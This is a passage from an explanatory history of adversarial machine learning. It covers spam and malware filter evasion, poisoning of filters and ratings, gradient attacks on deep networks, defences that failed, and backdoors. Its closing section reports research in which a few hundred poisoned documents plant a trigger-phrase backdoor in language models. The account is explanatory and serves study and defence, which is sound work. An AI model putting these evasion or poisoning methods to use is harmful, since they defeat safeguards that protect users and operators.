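It is unclear whether spammers made lasting progress. Some filtering techniques that had worked well on Hotmail's past mail lost their effect within a week of being deployed. But the organisers of a public series of filter tests found that filters did about equally well on old and new spam, as long as they had trained on recent mail. Filters trained on spam only a few weeks older did much worse. Spammers may have been rotating between tricks without getting better at evading filters that kept retraining, much as in Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment.

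### Image spam

In the mid-2000s, spammers began putting their advertisements in pictures. The message text was empty or innocuous, so a text filter had nothing suspicious to score. A Microsoft spam analyst recalled in *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012) that the 2006 outbreak far exceeded any earlier campaign and was the first major one the analyst had seen that was good at evading filters.

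Filter makers first stored digital fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers responded by changing each copy slightly, so that its fingerprint no longer matched. Filter makers also tried software that reads text in images, and spammers added noise to make the text harder to read. *Wild Patterns* notes that the resulting images looked like CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features, such as the number of colours and the area covered by text.

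According to IBM's security reports, image spam made up more than half of all spam at the end of 2006, began to decline in mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008. It returned briefly in 2011, reaching 8% of all spam. Better detection probably contributed to the decline. The size of the images may have too, because they are much larger than text and a spammer could send fewer messages in the same time.

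Estimates of image spam's peak share depend heavily on whose mail is counted. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (2013), analysed 5.1 million messages sent to addresses set up only to attract spam, and found that the share with image attachments never reached 5%. One address received a huge number of near-identical messages in 2006, which may have lowered that year's share. They also counted only attachments, which left out the pictures that some spammers linked to on the web.

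Image spam also exposes a gap in the theory of evasion. Lowd and Meek's cost function increases with every word a spammer removes from his ideal message. But he can hide all the words from the filter by moving them into a picture, and he loses almost nothing because the customer can still read them.

### Attempts to poison filters and ratings

Spammers with their own webmail accounts can try to poison a provider's filter by mislabelling messages. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

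This is much better evidence of poisoning than the odd emails Nelson had collected, because users have little innocent reason to report spam as legitimate on that scale. Bursztein did not say how many reports were involved or whether any spam got through as a result. He advised providers to limit how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data, and to compare each retrained classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic. He also recommended a curated set of examples that a new classifier must label correctly before it goes into service. This last check resembles RONI but tests the whole retrained classifier at once, which takes far less computing than testing every message.

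Recommender systems face a similar problem because they learn from ratings that almost anyone can submit. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) simulated fake ratings on a large set of film ratings and concluded that operators needed new ways to detect them. Real manipulation had already come to light in February 2004, when a fault on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the names of anonymous reviewers and the *New York Times* reported that some authors had praised their own books.

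Attackers also use ratings to do harm. In 2017, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein showed a post from a black-market forum about using Google to get rid of a competitor. Barreno and colleagues had imagined this motive for some attacks on availability. However, an attack on ratings isn't always an attack on machine learning, because a shop may just display the average rating.

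### Testing products from outside

In an early test of finished biometric products, Matsumoto and colleagues (2002) tried artificial gelatin fingers on 11 types of fingerprint system (*Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems*). The systems accepted fingers made with the owner's cooperation in 68% to 100% of attempts, and fingers made from a print left on a surface in about two-thirds of attempts or more.

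Matsumoto and colleagues needed a good copy of the right person's print, but they didn't need to know how the systems compared fingerprints. A system could compare the ridges correctly and still accept a fake finger because it didn't check whether the finger was alive.

The PDFrate test was closer to the laboratory work on classifiers. Researchers ran PDFrate as a public service that scored any PDF file a user uploaded. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov gave their simulated attackers different amounts of knowledge. All of them knew at least some of the features PDFrate used, which its designers had described publicly, and some also knew the training data, the type of classifier or both. Those without the training data used a surrogate classifier.

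PDFrate's scores and accuracy dropped substantially even under simple attacks. Its designers had proposed a defence, but Šrndić and Laskov found that it worked only if the attack was exactly the one the defender had anticipated. The genetic algorithm described above later evaded PDFrate every time. Because PDFrate was a research service that gave everyone exact scores, it was easier to attack than a product that only blocks or delivers a file.

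In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber found that Cylance, a commercial antivirus product based on machine learning, strongly favoured programs resembling a certain video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file could make the file appear harmless. They reported that this worked on nearly all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance then announced a fix. This was in effect a good word attack on a finished product, and the researchers found it by closely studying a copy of the software rather than by sending thousands of queries.

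A test of Gmail's malware detection suggests that optimised attacks can also work on large modern systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes attacks on a neural network that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send the file to the right malware detector. Google had published the network, so the attackers had full knowledge of this component. They fooled the network 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, and were able to send malware through Gmail. Against a version with a new defence, which Google put into service, attackers who could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The researchers suggested that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of calculating gradients.

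### Why learned intrusion detection was rare

Nearly every large mail service used a learned filter, but few networks relied on learned intrusion detectors, despite extensive research on them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson attributed this mainly to the difficulty of the task rather than to attackers who fooled the classifiers.

Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has to treat all unfamiliar traffic as a possible attack. Much of that traffic is harmless, because normal traffic varies enormously.

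Errors also do much more harm in detecting network attacks than in recommending books, where a wrong suggestion loses an online shop very little. If a network handles 10 million connections a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless connections raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms are real, and checking each false one for a minute would take about 167 hours of work every day.

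Even when a detector correctly reports something unusual, the operator still has to find out what it means. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. An alarm about an unusual pattern of connections might mean that an intruder is copying files, or that somebody has installed a new backup program. Sommer and Paxson also noted that training data is scarce and sound testing is difficult, since organisations seldom share real traffic.

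They considered evasion an interesting research problem but less urgent in practice. Exploiting a particular learning method takes time and expertise, and most attackers were looking for any vulnerable machine, not a specific one. This argument is weaker for a skilled attacker with a particular target. It also depends on learned detectors being rare, because an attacker has little reason to study a system that almost nobody uses.

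### What practitioners said about these attacks

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Poisoning worried interviewees more than any other attack. Kumar and colleagues thought this might be because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages in 2016, so the worry may not reflect how common poisoning attacks are.

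Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners in *"Why do so?"*. The title was a typical reply when practitioners were asked whether they protected their machine learning systems. Some of the same researchers had also interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, such as someone breaking into a server. This makes survey answers about how often attacks happen hard to interpret, because a respondent may count an ordinary break-in as an attack on the model or fail to recognise a real attack.

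In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues later compared the assumptions behind six common types of attack with how 271 practitioners said they used machine learning. They concluded that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had access to information that real attackers seldom have. Such assumptions are useful for finding the worst case, but an attack that depends on them is weak evidence of how likely an incident is.

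### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Industry researchers helped make the case that attackers use simpler methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) had authors from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. They first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which the attacker had used gradients.

They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest and found simple tricks that had been known for decades. They published screenshots of 100 evasive pages from this part of the study. In a 2023 talk, two members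 of the group listed 11 tactics that phishers were using, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023).

The sample provides limited evidence about attackers' use of gradients because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about, which lay close to its decision boundary. Gradient attacks such as those of Biggio and colleagues try to push the score well past the boundary. A successful one might therefore have produced a page that the detector confidently accepted, and that page would not have been in the sample.

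Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past detectors they could query but not inspect. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on algorithms for finding attacks. The number of queries doesn't measure the time a person spends deciding what to try next.

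Operators can also make queries less informative. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the first ones blocked attacks that depended on many attempts. Few cases reached the final layer, where deep learning was most useful. The response combined several layers and was delayed, so a spammer might not know which action had caused it. Lowd and Meek's algorithms would be hard to use in these conditions.

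Attackers who don't calculate gradients may still search systematically. Spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they found a version that got through. Bursztein described underground services that test a malicious file against many antivirus programs, and others that repackage files to avoid detection and offer a warranty. The early work on queries is therefore closer than the gradient methods to what real attackers did, although the attackers' procedures were less elegant.

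More recent measurements also suggest that attackers use simple methods. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) covers ten months of messages that passed every filter at five companies and that recipients then reported. Most belonged to small campaigns, so automated systems had little data to learn from. The attackers had usually registered the web addresses for their phishing pages long before sending the emails, which suggests that they prepared, but not that they used mathematical optimisation. The study could not include messages that fooled both the filters and the recipients.

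In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical because outsiders normally can't see a detector's gradients or query it freely, and because changing one feature of network traffic often changes others. It also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real gradient attack on such a detector, but it takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it is not an independent finding.

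### Attacks that nobody records

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) finds that many supposedly real-world attacks do not qualify as such. Most of the cases it reviews come from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. To qualify, an attack had to happen outside academia, against the operator's wishes and with malicious intent. Some of the cases that did not qualify were demonstrations by academics against real products. An attacker might use the same methods, but none was known to have done so.

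The lack of confirmed incidents is less reassuring because operators were not well equipped to find them. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) points out that developers were not designing learning systems to support later investigations, and recommends keeping suitable logs and raising an alert during an attack. Without such records, an investigator who finds a malicious file that got through may have no way to tell whether its author calculated the changes, copied them from a forum or was lucky. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that real attackers might compute gradients, but said that nobody could yet prove it.

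Poisoning is especially likely to go unrecorded, because it is harder to notice than evasion. The four attempts on Gmail stood out because they involved so many false reports, but an attacker who increased the number gradually, as in the boiling frog experiment, would have been harder to detect. Companies also have reasons not to publish what they find, since a detailed account can help the next attacker and worry customers. The public record is therefore much stronger evidence that most known evasion was simple than it is for any estimate of how common successful poisoning is.

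The prevalence of simple tricks also doesn't show that the laboratory attacks would fail. A spammer who can get through with a picture has no reason to train a surrogate classifier. If defenders block the simple methods, some attackers may turn to more elaborate ones, as spammers did in 2006 when they began varying and distorting their images. But a practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues thought that finding the best change to an input costs less than building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common pattern. Making gradients easier to calculate may therefore not make gradient attacks much more attractive to criminals.

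## Deep neural networks and the dispute over when the field began

Research on attacks grew quickly after 2014, mostly because of a discovery about image recognition that did not involve spammers or intruders. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that an accurate image-recognition network could be made to give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Their networks were deep, meaning that they passed an image through many layers of simple calculations, each using the results of the one before.

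### The smallest change that changes the label

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what such networks learn. It seemed safe to assume that a network would give nearly identical images the same label, because a tiny change can't turn a bus into a bird. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

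Here f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered image, and ‖r‖ is the straight-line size of the change. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network is confident of the label l, and c sets the weight given to the size of the change. The researchers tried different values of c and searched with L-BFGS, a method that follows the gradient and also estimates how the gradient is changing.

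The search succeeded for every image tried. It made AlexNet, a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, label a school bus and various other things as an ostrich. Across 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of a pixel's 256 brightness levels.

Random changes did far less harm than distortions designed for a particular network. In tests on handwritten digits, designed distortions of about 0.06 reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly.

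Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether an image designed to fool one network would fool others. They split 60,000 digit images into two halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and C on the second. B had different layer sizes from A, while C had the same ones. These are the error rates on images altered to fool A:

| Change to the image | Network A | Network B (same data) | Network C (other data) |
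|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26% | 6% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The smallest changes rarely fooled a network trained on other data, but enlarging them often worked. This fits the finding from the PDF experiments that attacks transfer better when they go well past the classifier's decision boundary.

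Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that such examples might be very unlikely to occur by chance but lie in tiny "pockets" close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number close to every real number. They also calculated an upper bound on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. These bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist.

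### An explanation from linear classifiers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas many researchers blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train.

Suppose a linear classifier has n features whose weights have an average size of m, and an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. He raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, so the score rises by

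ε · m · n

With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.01, the score rises by 1. Each pixel contributes only 0.0001, but all the contributions raise the score. If the direction of each change were random, most contributions would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

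x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the training loss at x)

They tried it on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The method was fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary and altered images, with equal weight on each, and its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size gave hardly any protection. But they tested the network with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Madry and colleagues (2017) later trained image networks on one-step attacks alone and found that an attack with several smaller steps made them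 misclassify every image.

For a linear classifier, this training is closely related to the penalties on large weights described earlier. It minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(ε · Σ|wᵢ| − margin))

where the margin is how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. Unlike in the theorem of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, the adversary can change every example by the full permitted amount, and the penalty is inside the loss, so it matters less and less for examples that the classifier labels correctly by a wide margin.

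Goodfellow and colleagues thought that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn similar weights from similar data. As evidence, they tested a linear classifier on images designed to fool the maxout network. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Other researchers have disputed this explanation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, report evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, do not have similar weights, and that some specially trained linear classifiers resist such attacks. They describe the cause of adversarial examples as an open question.

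### How similar was the 2013 evasion attack?

Biggio and colleagues published their gradient attack on PDF malware detectors a few months before Szegedy and colleagues published their work. All three groups calculated how changing the input would change a trained model's output, then moved the input in a harmful direction.

| | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 |
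|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Test the security of detectors | Understand what networks learn | Explain adversarial examples and produce them quickly |
| Goal of the search | The most confident wrong answer | The smallest change that gives a wrong answer | The largest training loss |
| Fixed in advance | The total change allowed | The wrong label | The change allowed to each pixel |
| Search | Many gradient steps | Many steps with L-BFGS | One gradient step |
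| Test on a model other than the one attacked | Surrogate trained on 100 files | Networks with other layers or training data | Other types of classifier |

The mathematical differences are small. Biggio and colleagues had listed L-BFGS among the methods they could have used. Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the permitted change and then did as much damage as possible within it, which is closer to the security researchers' approach than to that of Szegedy and colleagues.

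The difference in aims mattered more. An attacker wants to be sure of evading the classifier, so Biggio and colleagues looked for mistakes that it would make with high confidence. Someone studying a network's stability wants to find the smallest change that causes a mistake. According to *Wild Patterns*, Szegedy and colleagues had expected meaningful changes, such as to the background or the structure of an object, and were surprised that the changes were almost invisible. Biggio and colleagues also took inspiration for their method from a technique that Golland had developed for interpreting what a kernel classifier had learned.

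### The case for 2004

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that adversarial machine learning began in 2014. They dated the field to a 2004 study of spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek's work, and argued that deep network researchers had rediscovered much that was already known.

Meetings and publications support the view that the field began before the work on deep neural networks. NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on the subject in 2010. A workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany produced a report in 2013 on machine learning methods for computer security. An annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security reached its tenth edition in 2017.

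*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which has 13 references, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which has more, cite none of the earlier work on attacks against spam filters or other security classifiers. People trying to understand image recognition probably did not think of spam filters as relevant. The earlier work was probably not hard to find, since neural network researchers also published at NIPS, which hosted the workshop, and at the other leading machine learning conference where the 2012 paper on poisoning support vector machines appeared.

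Biggio and Roli gave several examples of rediscovered methods. Papernot and colleagues used surrogate classifiers against deep networks in 2017, four years after the PDF experiments. Madry and colleagues took repeated gradient steps and returned to the permitted region whenever a step left it, as Biggio and colleagues had done. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* also traces later attacks on deep image networks to the 2013 formulation.

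One of the looser parallels is Biggio and Roli's comparison of adversarial training with Dalvi and colleagues' filter. They described the filter as retraining on simulated attacks, but it mainly computed which original messages a spammer might have disguised. Lowd and Meek's retraining on padded spam was closer to adversarial training.

### The case for a new phenomenon

Several surveys credit Szegedy and colleagues with a narrower discovery. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) says they were the first to demonstrate that small changes to images can fool deep networks, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* makes a similar claim about imperceptible changes. These claims are consistent with research on attacks in general having started earlier.

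Szegedy and colleagues found that changes people could barely see made neural networks fail, even though the networks recognised ordinary photographs very well and received the same pixels that a person sees. Earlier work had not shown this, and the results on spam gave nobody a good reason to expect it. A padded spam message looks odd to anyone who reads it, and the filter errs because it ignores the order and meaning of words.

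Biggio and colleagues have the strongest claim to priority on images, based on a 2013 experiment in which they made a classifier mistake a 3 for a 7. But the classifier was linear and trained on only 100 images, and they did not look for the smallest change that would fool it. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with the term "adversarial example", says that Biggio and colleagues independently observed the phenomenon, and mentions the earlier spam research. This division of credit is fair, except that the digit experiment did not show that imperceptible changes to an image could fool an accurate deep network.

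Other surveys give Szegedy and colleagues too much credit. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says they were the first to discover the phenomenon, without limiting this to deep networks or invisible changes. Zhang and colleagues describe that discovery as the beginning of research on adversarial attack and defence, although they also mention early studies of attacks on older kinds of classifier.

The number of publications helps explain why many people accept the later date. In 2018 Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject posted to one preprint server in the previous two years. Anyone who entered the field then would mostly have read recent work on images. The count shows when the subject became popular, but not when it began.

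Biggio had a stake in the answer because he had co-written much of the work he thought others had overlooked. But he and Roli published a detailed timeline that readers could check, and thanked Goodfellow for comments on it. Their starting date is also open to question, since Wagner and Soto had published a systematic evasion attack on a learned intrusion detector in 2002, and Kearns and Li had presented their limit on malicious training data in 1988. It is reasonable to date the start of sustained research on attacks against learned classifiers to 2004, and the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks to 2013.

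### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

The security researchers' emphasis on adaptive attacks proved important for deep networks. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network assigns to each label. They reported that it reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% in one test. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that fooled distilled networks every time.

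Distillation had mainly hidden the gradient. A network typically turns a raw score h into a probability, which for two classes is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

The slope of this curve is p · (1 − p). At h = 2 it is about 0.1, so an attacker can tell which small changes help. Distillation can make the raw scores many times larger, and at h = 40 the slope is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer will usually round to zero. An attack that uses the probability then has no slope to follow, but the attacker can use the raw score instead, which still has a useful slope.

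Biggio and colleagues had run into the same problem with a neural network in 2013, before they added the mimicry term. *Wild Patterns* also notes that attackers could defeat distillation by using a surrogate classifier, another technique from the 2013 study.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed how common such mistakes were. They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted and found that seven relied on hiding or distorting gradients. Their attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

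The attackers adapted the attack to each defence. Some defences processed the image, for example by rounding pixel values, in a way that has no useful gradient. The attackers used the real processing to calculate the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. In the simplest case, they calculated the gradient as if the processed image were the original. Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. This also weakened the hope in several early studies that randomising a classifier would stop attackers from learning how to evade it.

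Combining many classifiers had been another early proposal for defense. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers. The group misclassified 91.1% of images when attacks were designed against all twelve networks, and still misclassified 87.9% when they were designed against only one.

Classifiers that are confident only near typical examples of a class held up better, at least for small models. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple network of this kind. It still mislabelled 55.4% of altered digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, so a system could have withheld those answers. Biggio and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2013 that a detector should accept only files close to known harmless ones. Such a detector would block more unfamiliar but harmless files, however, and Goodfellow and colleagues could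 not train deep versions of their network to be accurate.

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accepted that attacks aimed at a known defence often defeat it, but questioned whether every test should assume that the attacker knows the defence. They thought an attacker could plausibly know the classifier, but was less likely to know everything about a separate detector of suspicious inputs. This may be true of a particular product, but assuming it in general goes against Kerckhoffs' principle.

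### Backdoors as targeted poisoning

In most early poisoning experiments, researchers tried to make a classifier generally inaccurate. Around 2017, researchers began to study backdoors in deep networks. In one well-known example, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The network learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but it mistakes stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs.

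Under the 2010 classification, a backdoor attack is a causative attack on integrity. Biggio and Roli put it in that category, and Miller and colleagues describe it as targeted poisoning. The attacker needs the network to remain accurate on ordinary images, because otherwise nobody would use it. A defence such as RONI, which looks for a loss of accuracy, is therefore poorly suited to finding backdoors, just as it was to finding focused attacks on spam filters.

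Deep learning also gave attackers a new opportunity. Training a large network is expensive, so many developers start with one someone else has published. An attacker can publish a network that already contains a backdoor, and *Wild Patterns* notes that the backdoor can remain after another developer adapts the network to a new task. The spam filters of 2008 learned from their own users' mail, so early researchers on poisoning had little reason to consider this attack.

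### Whether small changes are the right test

Most research on attacks against deep networks allowed the attacker to make only small changes to an image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that few real attackers face this restriction. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so the criticism did not come only from security researchers who felt overlooked.

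A spammer who sent advertisements as images could use any font and background that left the text readable, so he had no particular image to preserve. A filter that withstood every change of two brightness levels per pixel might still have failed when he chose a different background.

Biggio and Roli had a related objection to looking for the smallest change that fools a classifier. The average size of that change describes how sensitive the classifier is, but a designer also needs to know how many attacks will succeed at each level of strength, which a security evaluation curve shows. Miller and colleagues added that larger changes may be easier to detect, so a stronger attack does not always have a better chance of success.

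Small changes are still worth studying. If nobody can see the difference between two pictures, the correct label must be the same, so researchers can count errors without asking people to judge every altered image. A network that fails this test has a real defect, even if a criminal would attack the network in another way. But passing the test is little evidence that a network can withstand attackers who are free to make larger changes.

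In theory, even small changes can be very hard to defend against. Gourdeau studied rules of the form "all of these conditions hold", which are among the simplest a program can learn. If an attacker may alter up to ρ yes-or-no features of each input, the number of training examples needed to learn such rules robustly grows at least in proportion to 2^ρ. Allowing ten more changes multiplies this lower bound by about 1,000. The result applies to a strict definition of robustness, under which the classifier must agree with the true rule on every altered input. The more common definition only requires the classifier to keep giving the original label, even if the change has made that label wrong.

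### Evasion and poisoning by 2025 and 2026

Neither evasion nor poisoning has a general solution. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network classified about 74% of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They estimated that people would reach only about 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. Rando and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that researchers had spent a decade on such narrowly defined problems without solving them. Language models are harder to defend and to test, because an attacker can write almost anything and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Companies also change their models frequently,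 which makes tests hard to repeat.

Recent poisoning research has raised doubts about measuring an attack by its share of the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that made language models of different sizes produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size they tested, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns a learner's overall error rate. The likely explanation resembles what happened to rare words in SpamBayes. If the phrase never occurs in honest documents, the attacker supplies all the evidence about what should follow it, and adding more honest text does not dilute that evidence. Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so the number may not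 stay constant for larger models or more complicated backdoors.
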